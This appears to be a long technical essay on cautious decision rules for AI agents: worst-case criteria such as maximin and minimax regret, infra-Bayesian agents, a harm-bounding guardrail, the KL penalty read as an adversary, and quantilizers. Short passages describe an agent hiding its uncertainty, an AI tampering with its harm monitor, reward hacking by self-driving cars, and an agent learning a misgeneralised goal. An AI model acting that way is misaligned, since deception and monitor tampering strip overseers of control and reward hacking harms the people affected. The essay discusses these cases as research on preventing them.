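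An agent can also be cautious without a detector. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested language-model agents that use software tools on a user's behalf. The experimenters added a few lines telling the agents that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. However, to follow the instruction, an agent has to predict consequences and judge whether they are harmful, so the method relies on the agent's world model and its grasp of human values.

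An agent with bad goals might also hide its uncertainty and never ask. Plaut accepts this and presents the programme as a way to train agents that are unsure of their objective and so have a reason to ask. Plaut does not present it as a way to catch agents that are already deceiving people.

### The price of caution

Every situation is new in some respect, even if only the date has changed. Suppose an agent monitors 1,000 independent features and stops whenever one of them takes a value that occurs less than 1 per cent of the time. An ordinary situation passes every check with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the agent hardly ever acts. To stop in only 1 per cent of ordinary situations, it must ignore any value more common than about 1 in 100,000, so it would carry on despite a gas reading that occurs on one ordinary night in 50,000.

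False alarms are a problem even for a single score. Li and colleagues measured confidence-based methods that, roughly, let through 95 per cent of familiar inputs and 60 per cent of foreign ones. If one situation in a thousand is foreign, then out of 100,000 situations such a detector will catch 40 of the 100 foreign ones and raise about 5,000 false alarms. A supervisor who gets 125 false alarms for every real one may soon stop paying attention. Better models of probability still need a threshold, and *3D Anomaly Detection for Sensor-Based Industrial Inspection* notes that choosing one to give a desired rate of false alarms is no easier with an exact likelihood than with any other score.

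The agent could ignore differences that don't matter. Good image networks already do this to some extent, since designers build them to recognise a cat anywhere in a picture. But a network can't flag a difference it ignores. When Li and colleagues trained a network to give low-confidence answers on foreign images, it became over 10 per cent less accurate on familiar objects in altered images, which they would have wanted it to recognise as normal.

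*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes the underlying difficulty as one of specification, because designers have to say which unfamiliar states an agent should handle, or which changes should leave its behaviour the same. Engineers can probably write that list for a pipe inspector, but for an agent that might turn a diamond or a patient into its mirror image, the list would have to contain much of what people value. The rule "stay within what is familiar" was attractive because it seemed to make such a list unnecessary.

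## Optimising for the worst case

A rule for staying in familiar situations has to specify which differences matter. "Do as well as possible in the worst case" seems to need much less, since it includes no reference distribution or measure of similarity. An agent can follow it without assigning any probabilities. Much of the theory dates from around 1950, when statisticians and economists wanted rules for people who have no idea how likely each possibility is.

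### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose a trader can spend Saturday selling ice cream from a van (option A) or coffee in a basement café (option B). The van earns 0 in rain and 10 in sun, while the café earns 4 either way.

*Maximin* chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. The van's worst outcome is 0 and the café's is 4, so maximin chooses the café. *Minimax regret* chooses the option whose largest shortfall from the best choice in the same weather is smallest. The van's largest shortfall is 4, in rain, and the café's is 6, in sun, so minimax regret chooses the van. *Equal weighting* treats every state as equally likely and chooses the option with the highest average, which is also the van.

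| | Rain | Sun | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ice-cream van | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| B, basement café | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

If u(a, s) is the payoff of option a in state s, maximin chooses the a with the highest minₛ u(a, s). Minimax regret chooses the a with the lowest maxₛ [max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s)], where b ranges over the available options.

Under maximin, the trader would still choose the café even if the van earned a million in the sun. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, describe this focus on the state with the lowest payoffs as a central objection to the rule. Minimax regret can reverse its ranking of two options when a third becomes available. Suppose the trader could also sell umbrellas, earning 10 in rain and losing 10 in sun. The van's regret in rain rises to 10,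 while the café's largest regret is still 6, so the rule now picks the café, even though it ranks the umbrellas last. An AI that keeps learning to do new things would often face this problem.

### Worst cases over inputs, models and utility functions

A worst case is always the worst member of some collection, which researchers call the *uncertainty set*. In AI safety, the phrase covers at least three different collections:

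- *Inputs*: the designers want a trained system that never fails badly, whatever input it receives. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used "worst case" this way in 2018, when he discussed how to find the inputs that make a system fail catastrophically and train the failures away.
- *Models of the world*: the agent doesn't know which of several models is true. It calculates each plan's expected utility under each model and judges the plan by the lowest figure.
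- *Utility functions*: the agent may know what a plan will do but not how much each result matters. It judges the plan by the candidate utility function that gives it the lowest score.

For the AI that runs a family's boiler, these would be a strange thermometer reading, a possibly blocked flue, and doubt about whether the family cares more about warmth or bills. A guarantee about one provides little assurance about the others, since the controller might respond sensibly to every possible thermometer reading and still have the wrong model of the flue. The trader's rain and sun are states of the world, and most of the classical theory concerns uncertainty about such states.

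### Rules that ignore duplicated states

Suppose the trader starts to distinguish light rain from heavy rain. The van still earns 0 in both and the café still earns 4 in both. The van's average over the three states is now 10/3 (about 3.3), so the café ranks first under equal weighting. Maximin still picks the café and minimax regret still picks the van, because duplicating the rain column changes neither the lowest payoff in a row nor the largest regret.

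*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) and *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1972) made this property an axiom. In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, Maskin (1979) says that it captures complete ignorance better than any other axiom, because dividing a state into substates should not affect the decision. The property is also the best argument that a worst-case target doesn't depend on the world model, since an ontology shift often divides old states into finer ones.

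Milnor's characterisation of maximin uses seven axioms:

- *Ordering*: the rule ranks all the options, with ties allowed and no cycles.
- *Symmetry*: the labels of the options and states don't matter.
- *Domination*: an option that pays more in every state is better.
- *Continuity*: if one option is at least as good as another while their payoffs approach some limit, it is at least as good at the limit.
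- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: adding an option doesn't change how the rule ranks the others.
- *Column duplication*: adding a copy of an existing state changes nothing.
- *Convexity*: if two options tie, tossing a fair coin between them is at least as good as either.

Maximin is the only rule that satisfies all seven. The first half of the argument shows that duplication makes the middle outcomes irrelevant. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short version of it, which runs as follows with payoffs of 0 and 10:

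1. With two states, an option that pays (0, 10) ties with one that pays (10, 0), by symmetry.
2. Split the second state into two copies. The options now pay (0, 10, 10) and (10, 0, 0), and they still tie.
3. By symmetry again, (10, 0, 0) ties with (0, 0, 10). So (0, 0, 10) ties with (0, 10, 10).
4. An option that pays (0, 5, 10) is at least as good as (0, 0, 10) and no better than (0, 10, 10), so it ties with both.

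Only the best and worst outcomes can now matter. Arrow and Hurwicz proved this without assuming continuity or convexity, but they did assume a version of domination that covers ties. Their result allows a rule that depends only on the best outcome, as well as *Hurwicz's rule*, which takes a weighted average of the best and the worst.

Convexity rules these out. The options (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) tie, and a coin toss between them is worth (0, 5, 5), which convexity requires to be at least as good as either. So lowering the best outcome from 10 to 5 doesn't make an option worse. Repeating the step lowers it to 2.5, then 1.25, and eventually towards 0, so only the worst outcome matters.

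Puppe and Schlag give a similar characterisation of minimax regret. They weaken the condition on irrelevant alternatives, so that adding an option must preserve the old ranking only if, in each state, some old option is at least as good as the new one. Adding the umbrellas may therefore change the ranking, since nothing else earns as much in rain. They also require that mixing the same unavoidable risk into every option doesn't change the ranking.

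### The price of ignoring duplicates

An awkward consequence of the derivation is that maximin ranks (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) equally, even though the second option is better by 10 in one state and the same in the others. A maximin AI would be indifferent between heating the house on one kind of night and heating it on two, as long as some third kind of night stayed cold under both plans.

Gustafsson (2022) turns this into an impossibility theorem in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*. No transitive rule can satisfy symmetry, ignore duplicated states, ignore irrelevant options and always prefer an option that is better in at least one state and worse in none. Each well-known rule violates at least one of these requirements.

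| Rule | Ignores duplicated states | Ignores irrelevant options | Always prefers an option that is better somewhere and worse nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hurwicz's rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No | No |
| Leximin | No | Yes | Yes |

*Leximin* is the obvious fix for maximin. When the worst outcomes tie, it compares the second worst, then the third worst, and so on. But this makes its ranking depend on how many states give each outcome. It is indifferent between (2, 1) and (1, 2), but if the second state splits into two copies, it prefers (1, 2, 2) to (2, 1, 1).

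Gustafsson concludes that sensitivity to how we divide up states is a problem for every plausible rule, so it can't be a special objection to equal weighting. A reader of the Hurwicz post made the related point that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the middling cases. Gustafsson's argument is a strong defence of equal weighting but a weaker objection to maximin as a safety rule, because designers may not mind some unhelpful ties if duplicating states leaves the other verdicts unchanged.

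Gustafsson also considers a way to make the list of states less arbitrary. We could treat two states as distinct only if some possible option has outcomes in them that we aren't rationally required to value equally. Gustafsson expects this to produce an enormous number of states. An AI would also need values before it could draw up the list, because it would have to know which outcomes are equally good.

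The uniqueness of maximin also depends on an assumption about payoffs. Puppe and Schlag show that Milnor's proof assumes the same payoffs can occur in every state. Suppose a firm can earn only 0 or 1 in a recession and only 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. Milnor's axioms then also allow a rule that ignores recessions whenever a boom is possible and applies maximin to the booms alone. This is a concern for AI safety because every outcome of a catastrophe may be worse than every outcome of an ordinary day, in which case the axioms would allow an agent to ignore catastrophes. Puppe and Schlag recover maximin by assuming that the payoff ranges of different states overlap, and by adding an axiom about mixing in a payoff that is the same for every option in every state.

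Even so, duplication shows that a worst-case rule has an advantage over KL divergence, which can be as large for a moved curtain cord as for carbon monoxide. The worst-case rule ignores the cord, because moving it changes no payoff, but responds to the gas. Expected utility in Jeffrey's form also does this, but it needs probabilities. Both rely on the utility function to distinguish the gas from the cord.

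### Discovering that the river can flood

Now suppose the trader learns that the river can flood. The van could drive to higher ground and earn 1, but the café would lose 5 in ruined stock. The café's worst outcome falls from 4 to −5 while the van's stays at 0, so maximin switches from the café to the van. Minimax regret still selects the van, since the café's regret in a flood is 6 and the van's largest regret is still 4. But it would switch to the café if the trader learned that the road might close, leaving the van earning 0 and the café earning 7, because the van's largest regret would rise to 7.

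Economists call such discoveries *growing awareness*. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model a person whose set of possibilities expands. The person might become aware of a new consequence, such as ruined stock, or a new option, such as selling umbrellas. They might also discover a new link between an option and a consequence. The trader may have known about floods and ruined stock without realising that a flood could ruin the stock in this café. According to Karni and Vierø, a person who discovers such a link gives weight to states they had treated as impossible.

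In their model, each old state loses probability to the new states in proportion to what it had, so the relative likelihoods of the old states stay the same. If the trader gave rain a probability of 0.7 and sun 0.3, and now gives a flood 0.1, the others fall to 0.63 and 0.27. This rule limits the effect of learning about the flood, though it doesn't determine how likely the flood is. Before the discovery, the café's expected earnings are 4 and the van's are 3. If the flood has probability p, they become 4 − 9p and 3 − 2p, so the trader should stay with the café unless p is more than one in seven. Under maximin, the trader switches to the van even if the chance of a flood is one in a billion.

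A discovery can also remove possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the model so that finding a new consequence may rule out states the person had thought possible. If the trader learned that it never rains in July, the van's worst outcome would rise from 0 to 10, and maximin would favour it over the café even without a flood.

The choice maximin recommends can reverse even when nothing new has become possible. Suppose the café's payoff of 4 in rain is an average. Three-quarters of rainy days are light, when the café earns 6, and the rest are heavy, when it loses 2. The van earns 0 on both. Before distinguishing light rain from heavy, a trader using maximin compares 4 with 0 and picks the café. Afterwards, the trader compares −2 with 0 and picks the van. The lowest of several payoffs can't be higher than their average, so an agent that describes the world more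 finely will tend to find worse worst cases. The split doesn't change expected utility.

Designers might try to prepare an agent for such surprises. Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine, and who assign some utility to these. An expected-utility agent can give such a prospect a small weight, but a maximin agent gives it full weight if it is the worst case. If a maximin agent thinks the worst that could follow any option is some unknown disaster worth −100, it has no basis for choosing between them.

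### A worst case needs a utility function

All these comparisons rely on the numbers in the table. An agent that can't tell what 0, 4 and 10 stand for in its new world model can't rank worst outcomes either. The AI that counted carbon atoms scores every plan at zero once its model contains only quantum fields, so every plan has the same worst case and maximin can't choose between them. The general maximin rule has statement independence, but an agent needs a utility function to apply it to a decision, and that function may stop working when the ontology changes.

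The agent could judge each action by its lowest score under any of its *translations* of the old utility function. In the sealed box example, two maps tie and disagree about which new state, p or q, is the diamond. Aiming for p scores 1 under one map and 0 under the other, so its worst case is 0, and the same is true of aiming for q. Tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected score of one half under both maps, so a maximin agent prefers the coin toss. It would prefer even more to trade the box for something worth 0.6 under both maps. This is sensible when a translation is in doubt, but the agent must already have a set of translations that includes a good one.

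Comparing several utility functions also requires a common scale. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents, because every plan keeps its rank. But it can change which function gives a plan its lowest score. Suppose the boiler AI can heat the house all evening or for an hour, and doesn't know whether the family cares about comfort or bills.

| Scale | All evening: comfort, bills | One hour: comfort, bills | Maximin picks | Minimax regret picks |
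|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 1 | 2, 6 | One hour | One hour |
| Bills × 10 | 5, 10 | 2, 60 | All evening | One hour |
| Comfort × 10 | 50, 1 | 20, 6 | One hour | All evening |

Under maximin, multiplying the bills function by ten makes the AI choose the more expensive plan, because the scores for bills are then too large to determine the minimum. Under minimax regret, scaling up the comfort function instead makes the AI switch plans, because larger scores produce larger regrets.

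A common remedy is to rescale each function so that its worst possible outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. The scaling then depends on which outcomes the AI knows about. Suppose both functions originally ran from 0 to 10. Dividing each by 10 keeps the verdicts in the top row. Then the AI learns that a house on a hot spring can earn money from its heating, which would score 100 for bills. To keep bills between 0 and 1, the AI must now divide the bills scores by 100 instead of 10. The regret from heating all evening falls from 0.5 to 0.05, while the regret from heating for an hour stays at 0.3. Minimax regret therefore switches to heating all evening, even though this house has no hot spring and neither plan has changed.

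### How wide to make the uncertainty set

A worst-case rule can also fail by considering too many possibilities. Any plan that uses the family's boiler carries some risk of carbon monoxide, which was worth −90 in the earlier example, while a cold house was worth 0. If the AI takes the worst case over *states*, it values every such plan at −90 and leaves the boiler off all winter.

Taking the worst case over *models* gives a less absurd result, because the AI can use probabilities within each model. If the set contains only a model in which the flue is clear, running the boiler normally has an expected utility of 4, so the AI heats the house. If the set also contains a model in which the flue is blocked, running the boiler has an expected utility of −44 in that model, so the AI leaves it off.

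One theory for choosing such sets is *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. Its usual guarantees assume that one of these hypotheses is true. This is a poor assumption for an agent smaller than the world, because a complete description of the world may not fit inside the agent.

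An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. Suppose a bus is always on time on even-numbered days, but on odd-numbered days its timing follows a pattern too complicated for the agent to learn. The hypothesis "on time on even days" stands for the set of all probability distributions that agree with it. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility over this set is highest, so it relies on the bus on even days and prepares for the worst on odd ones. If the true distribution is in the set, the policy's expected utility will be at least that minimum.

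If the agent updated each distribution separately on new evidence and then took a new worst case, it might abandon a plan that it had good reason to adopt. Kosoy and Appel's agents avoid this by also keeping track of how probable each distribution made the past observations, and how much utility the plan would have produced had events gone differently. The designers still have to choose the set of hypotheses, and a set that omits the possibility of carbon monoxide gives no protection from it. If the set allows everything, the worst case is equally bad whatever the agent does, so optimising for it gives no protection either.

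Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that has a collection of world models and maximises its worst-case expected reward over a subset of them, chosen partly on the evidence. A single number controls how many models it considers, and so how pessimistic it is. At each step it can hand the decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy the designers know to be safe.

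They prove that, given an assumption about which models the agent has, its designers can bring the probability that it never causes an "unprecedented event" as close to certainty as they like by making it pessimistic enough. They also prove that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, while the chance that it asks for help approaches zero.

The first result holds even for precedents that the designers care about but can't define. Roughly, for an event that has never happened, the agent should have a model that fits all past data and predicts terrible rewards once the event occurs. A pessimistic enough agent takes that model seriously and avoids the event. Hypotheses of this kind make imitation dangerous, but they help a pessimistic agent. The agent's own models must still be able to express the event, so the result depends on the agent's ontology. The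 pessimism theorem also applies to an idealised agent that nobody could build exactly.

### Bounding the risk of harm

Designers could build a separate check that is pessimistic only about harm, instead of making the agent pessimistic about everything. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that estimates the harm from each action under many theories of the world and blocks the action if the estimate is too high under any plausible theory. They compare this to consulting a committee when one unknown member is right. The committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as that member's, even if a majority would outvote them.

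To keep out absurd theories, the guardrail ranks theories by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. Suppose four theories disagree about an action:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Kept if α = 0.2 | Kept if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
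| Second | 0.30 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 0.15 | 40% | No | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 90% | No | No |

With α = 0.2 the highest remaining estimate is 2 per cent, and with α = 0.1 it is 40 per cent. The probability-weighted average over all four theories is about 12 per cent. So a "worst case" over a narrow set of theories can be less cautious than a weighted average over all of them.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the set. The highest estimate in the set is then never below the true risk. This holds even if the process generating the data changes. When the data are independent draws from a fixed process, the guardrail can use a simpler method, which is to multiply each theory's probability by its predicted chance of harm and use the estimate from the theory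 with the largest product. After enough data, that estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

Both results require the true theory to be on the list from the start. The required α can also be tiny. In the paper's experiment, an agent chose repeatedly from ten actions with unknown rewards, for up to 25 steps. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run, so the most rewarding actions tended to be the most dangerous. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely descriptions of the rewards. For the agent to be 95 per cent sure of keeping the true one, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

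The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned very little. When α was close to 1, it rejected hardly anything and the agent often died. Between these extremes, the worst-case guardrail did slightly better or slightly worse than one that averaged the theories' estimates. When α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the worst-case guardrail in practice, although the test was small and the harm artificial.

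The theory does help solve an old problem with goals about inputs. One theory might define harm by what actually happens, and another by what the monitoring system records. While the monitor works, both fit the data equally well, so the AI can't tell which one its designers meant. A small enough α keeps both in the set. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the monitor as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. An agent that adopted only the most probable theory might choose the other one and not treat tampering as harmful.

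The guardrail needs data about harm, although the designers don't have to write down a definition of it. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to get these data. They also list the problems of estimating the probabilities efficiently, finding the most cautious plausible theory quickly, and preventing the agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimator. An ontology shift adds another difficulty, because each new theory needs its own account of which events count as harmful.

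### Minimax regret and goal misgeneralisation

There is more practical evidence about worst cases over training environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies agents like the CoinRun player, which learned to run right because the coin was always at that end of the level. In the paper's main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse could learn to go to the cheese or to the corner. Only *distinguishing levels*, where the cheese is somewhere else, can show which goal it learned.

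Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible average, so the theorem counts a policy as a success if it comes within ε of that average, with rewards between 0 and 1. If distinguishing levels make up at most a share ε of training, some policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere still counts as a success, though the theorem doesn't show that training will find it. For example, if 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average during training. If every level it meets later is distinguishing, it may lose nearly all the available reward.

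The second theorem replaces the average with minimax regret. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest short of the best possible, and training tries to reduce that shortfall, called regret. Any policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward on *any* mix of the available levels. This is because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mix of them. A mouse that ignores the cheese can't meet this standard, because the adversary will keep choosing levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

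Plain maximin doesn't offer the same protection, because some mazes are unsolvable. If walls surround the cheese, every policy scores zero, and an adversary that minimises the score will choose such mazes. When the team tried this, about 80 per cent of the adversary's stored levels were unsolvable for most training mixes, compared with 18 per cent of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. An unsolvable maze has a regret of zero, since no policy could have done better, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose it, and nobody has to delete such mazes by hand.

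The main experiments used three kinds of grid maze. The first had the cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish, so the mouse might learn to seek the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training levels, which could teach the mouse to collect keys for their own sake. The team varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 10 per cent to one in 100,000, and tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels.

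Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one made up about 10 per cent of the training mix in the corner and keys environments, and about 1 per cent in the dish environment. In an earlier CoinRun experiment, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels was enough. Training longer helped only a little. On the dish mazes, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

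The regret-based methods all learned the right goal in the corner mazes when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some managed with fewer. The simpler method stores levels with high regret and trains on them again. The more advanced method also makes small random changes to those levels, so it can produce many variants of a rare but useful level. When the experimenters gave the advanced method the exact best score for each level, it was very robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

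Outside such experiments, nobody knows the exact best scores, so a practical method has to estimate regret, for instance by comparing the agent's current score with the best it has achieved on that level. This worked badly in the key-and-chest mazes, where the advanced method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely reached a high score when chests were scarce, so the method underestimated its regret on those levels. The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find. When the training mix contained none, the advanced method succeeded only if its random changes could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

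Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic that the approach will improve as AI does, since a more capable system can also be a more capable adversary. Such an adversary could plausibly get better at finding hard levels, but that won't help if the reward is wrong on those levels. The theorems assume that the reward is right and that the space of levels is fixed. The adversary can put the cheese anywhere in the maze, but if the simulator can't represent poisoned cheese, training will never include it.

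## How a limit on departure follows from a worst-case rule

A rule to stay close to known behaviour can follow from a rule to do as well as possible in the worst case. Suppose designers have checked an agent's proxy only on ordinary behaviour. An agent that plans for the worst case must allow for large errors in the proxy everywhere else, so it does best by staying near the behaviour they checked.

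Large errors are likely when a proxy leaves something out. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, imagines a world whose value is its happiness x plus its beauty y, where limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ from exceeding 20. The world starts with 3 of each, for a total value of 6. An agent that measures only happiness starts by using up the spare resources, which raises the total to about 6.6. It then trades away beauty for more happiness until it has 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than where it began. Someone who checked the proxy only near the start would have found that it worked.

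### The KL penalty as an imaginary opponent

The KL penalty used to train language models can be read as a worst-case rule. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) showed that an agent with a KL penalty of weight β behaves as if it were playing against an adversary who changes the rewards.

The agent first chooses a policy p. The adversary then subtracts an amount C(x) from the reward r(x) of each action x, where a negative C(x) raises the reward. It has a limited budget, which Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, write as

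Σₓ p₀(x) exp(C(x)/β) ≤ 1,

where p₀ is the reference distribution. The lowest expected reward the adversary can leave is exactly the penalised reward:

min_C Σₓ p(x) (r(x) − C(x)) = Σₓ p(x) r(x) − β D(p ‖ p₀).

This follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a standard result that expresses KL divergence as a maximum. The proof is short. Call the left-hand side of the budget Z, and let w(x) = p₀(x) exp(C(x)/β) / Z, which is itself a probability distribution. Taking logarithms and averaging over p gives

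Σₓ p(x) C(x) − β ln Z = β D(p ‖ p₀) − β D(p ‖ w).

The adversary can lower the expected reward by at most β D(p ‖ p₀), because a divergence is never negative and the budget keeps ln Z at or below zero. It reaches that limit by setting C(x) = β ln(p(x)/p₀(x)).

Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 10 and reference probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and β is 2. The best policy weights the actions by 0.99 × e^(1/2) ≈ 1.63 and 0.01 × e^(10/2) ≈ 1.48, which gives probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48.

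| Policy | Chance of second action | Expected reward before changes | Rewards after changes | Expected reward after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the reference | 0.01 | 1.09 | 1 and 10 | 1.09 |
| Best against the adversary | 0.48 | 5.29 | 2.27 and 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Always take the second action | 1 | 10 | 0.79 for the second | 0.79 |

Against the best policy, the adversary raises the first reward by 1.27 and cuts the second by 7.73, so both become 2.27. Ortega and Lee prove that the rewards always end up equal. If one action still had a higher reward, the agent could gain by choosing it more often.

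Unusual actions are risky because the adversary's budget allows larger cuts to their rewards. Cutting the second reward by 7.73 uses about 0.48 of the budget of 1, but the same cut to the first reward would use about 47. The adversary can cut the first reward by at most 0.02. If an action never occurs under the reference distribution, the adversary can cut its reward without limit, which corresponds to an infinite KL divergence.

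Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world where an agent earns 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is beside the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards it and raises the rewards for stepping towards the water. A heavier penalty on departure makes the agent robust to a stronger adversary but lowers the score it can guarantee.

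The guarantee covers only changes within the budget, and these aren't always the errors that designers would worry about. Suppose the first action really is worth 1, as the proxy says, but the second is worth only 3. This exceeds the budget, because the adversary can't cut one reward without raising another. The policy then earns about 1.95 on average, less than the 2.27 it was supposed to guarantee. In general, an error C can lower the guarantee by up to

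β ln Σₓ p₀(x) exp(C(x)/β),

which here is 0.56. Designers therefore need a limit on an *exponential* average of the proxy's errors under the reference distribution. For heavy-tailed errors that average is infinite, which is another way to see why the KL penalty fails against them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the law depends critically on the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure.

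### Proxies that are only correlated with the goal

A more natural assumption is that the proxy and the true reward are correlated in ordinary conditions, which is how Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy in *Correlated Proxies*. In one of their examples, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the cars' designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

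Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case over *every* reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. Let m be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Then its gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

r m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

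Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of P(s)/Q(s) − 1 under the new distribution P, where Q is the reference distribution. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), so either divergence can be calculated from the other.

For example, let r be 0.8 and m be 2. If χ² is 5, the true reward rises by at least 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 13, the lower limit is 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2, so the new policy might be worse than the old one despite its high proxy score. In situations that the reference policy never reaches, the correlation does not constrain the true reward, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low.

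This χ² compares how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action, so someone has to describe the states. Comparing only the probabilities of actions would avoid that requirement, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty of that kind can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than usual led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

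The best penalty on states and actions closed about 86 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and one trained on the true reward. The penalties on actions alone did no better than the reference policy. These results use the best weight for each kind of penalty, which designers would struggle to identify without the true reward. In the language-model test, where the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, the chi-squared penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty.

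A quantilizer that chooses whole plans can guarantee a limit on how much more likely any state becomes, without listing the states. If it makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was when people were making the plans, then no state that the plans lead to becomes more than 1/q times as likely either, provided the world still responds to plans as it did then.

### From an average error to a quantilizer

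Jessica Taylor showed in *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) that one assumption about error leads exactly to a quantilizer. Let U be the proxy, V the unknown true utility and γ the reference distribution over actions. The designers know only that the average gap between U and V under γ is at most k. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over every V within this bound, and it can also do nothing, which is worth 0.

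1. The worst V never exceeds U, since an adversary wouldn't waste any of the error on making things better.
2. The adversary does most damage by putting all the error on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is 1/q, the agent loses k/q.
3. So the agent can guarantee the average of U under its policy, minus k/q.
4. For any given q, a quantilizer has the highest average U, so the best policy is a quantilizer with the best choice of q. If even that can't guarantee more than 0, the agent does nothing.

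The boiler AI's four actions have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 under γ. Suppose their proxy utilities are 0, 4, 8 and 10, and the last action is turning the heating up full and closing the vents.

| Limit on average error, k | Best q | What the AI does | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | Closes the vents every time | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Closes the vents one time in five | 7.4 |
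| 0.5 | 0.4 | Closes the vents one time in 20 | 3.85 |
| 3 | – | Nothing | 0 |

The original argument for quantilizers leaves the choice of q to designers. Here q follows from how well they have tested the proxy, so a better-tested proxy allows harder optimisation.

### Gillen's soft optimisation

In January 2023 the AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen, who had not at first known of Taylor's proof, published a more general version. In place of a single proxy, the agent has a probability distribution φ over utility functions, perhaps learned from examples of people doing tasks well and badly. For each policy π, φ says how likely each possible value between 0 and 1 is. Designers test φ by how surprised it is by the true value, on average over normal policies:

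E[−log φ(V(π) | π)] ≤ B, for π drawn from γ.

They could estimate B by keeping some examples back from training. They could also use theoretical bounds, but these tend to be loose. Gillen cites one that puts a digit-recognition network's error at no more than about 16 per cent, when its estimated error is 1.8 per cent.

Now let the agent choose its policy from another distribution p, and let 1/q be the largest factor by which p raises any policy's probability. The quantilizer argument applies to any quantity that is never negative. Surprise can be negative when φ is a density, so Gillen adds a constant C, the largest value that log φ can take. (Gillen's own definition of C has the opposite sign, which must be a slip.) The result is

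E[−log φ(V(π) | π)] + C ≤ (B + C) / q, for π drawn from p.

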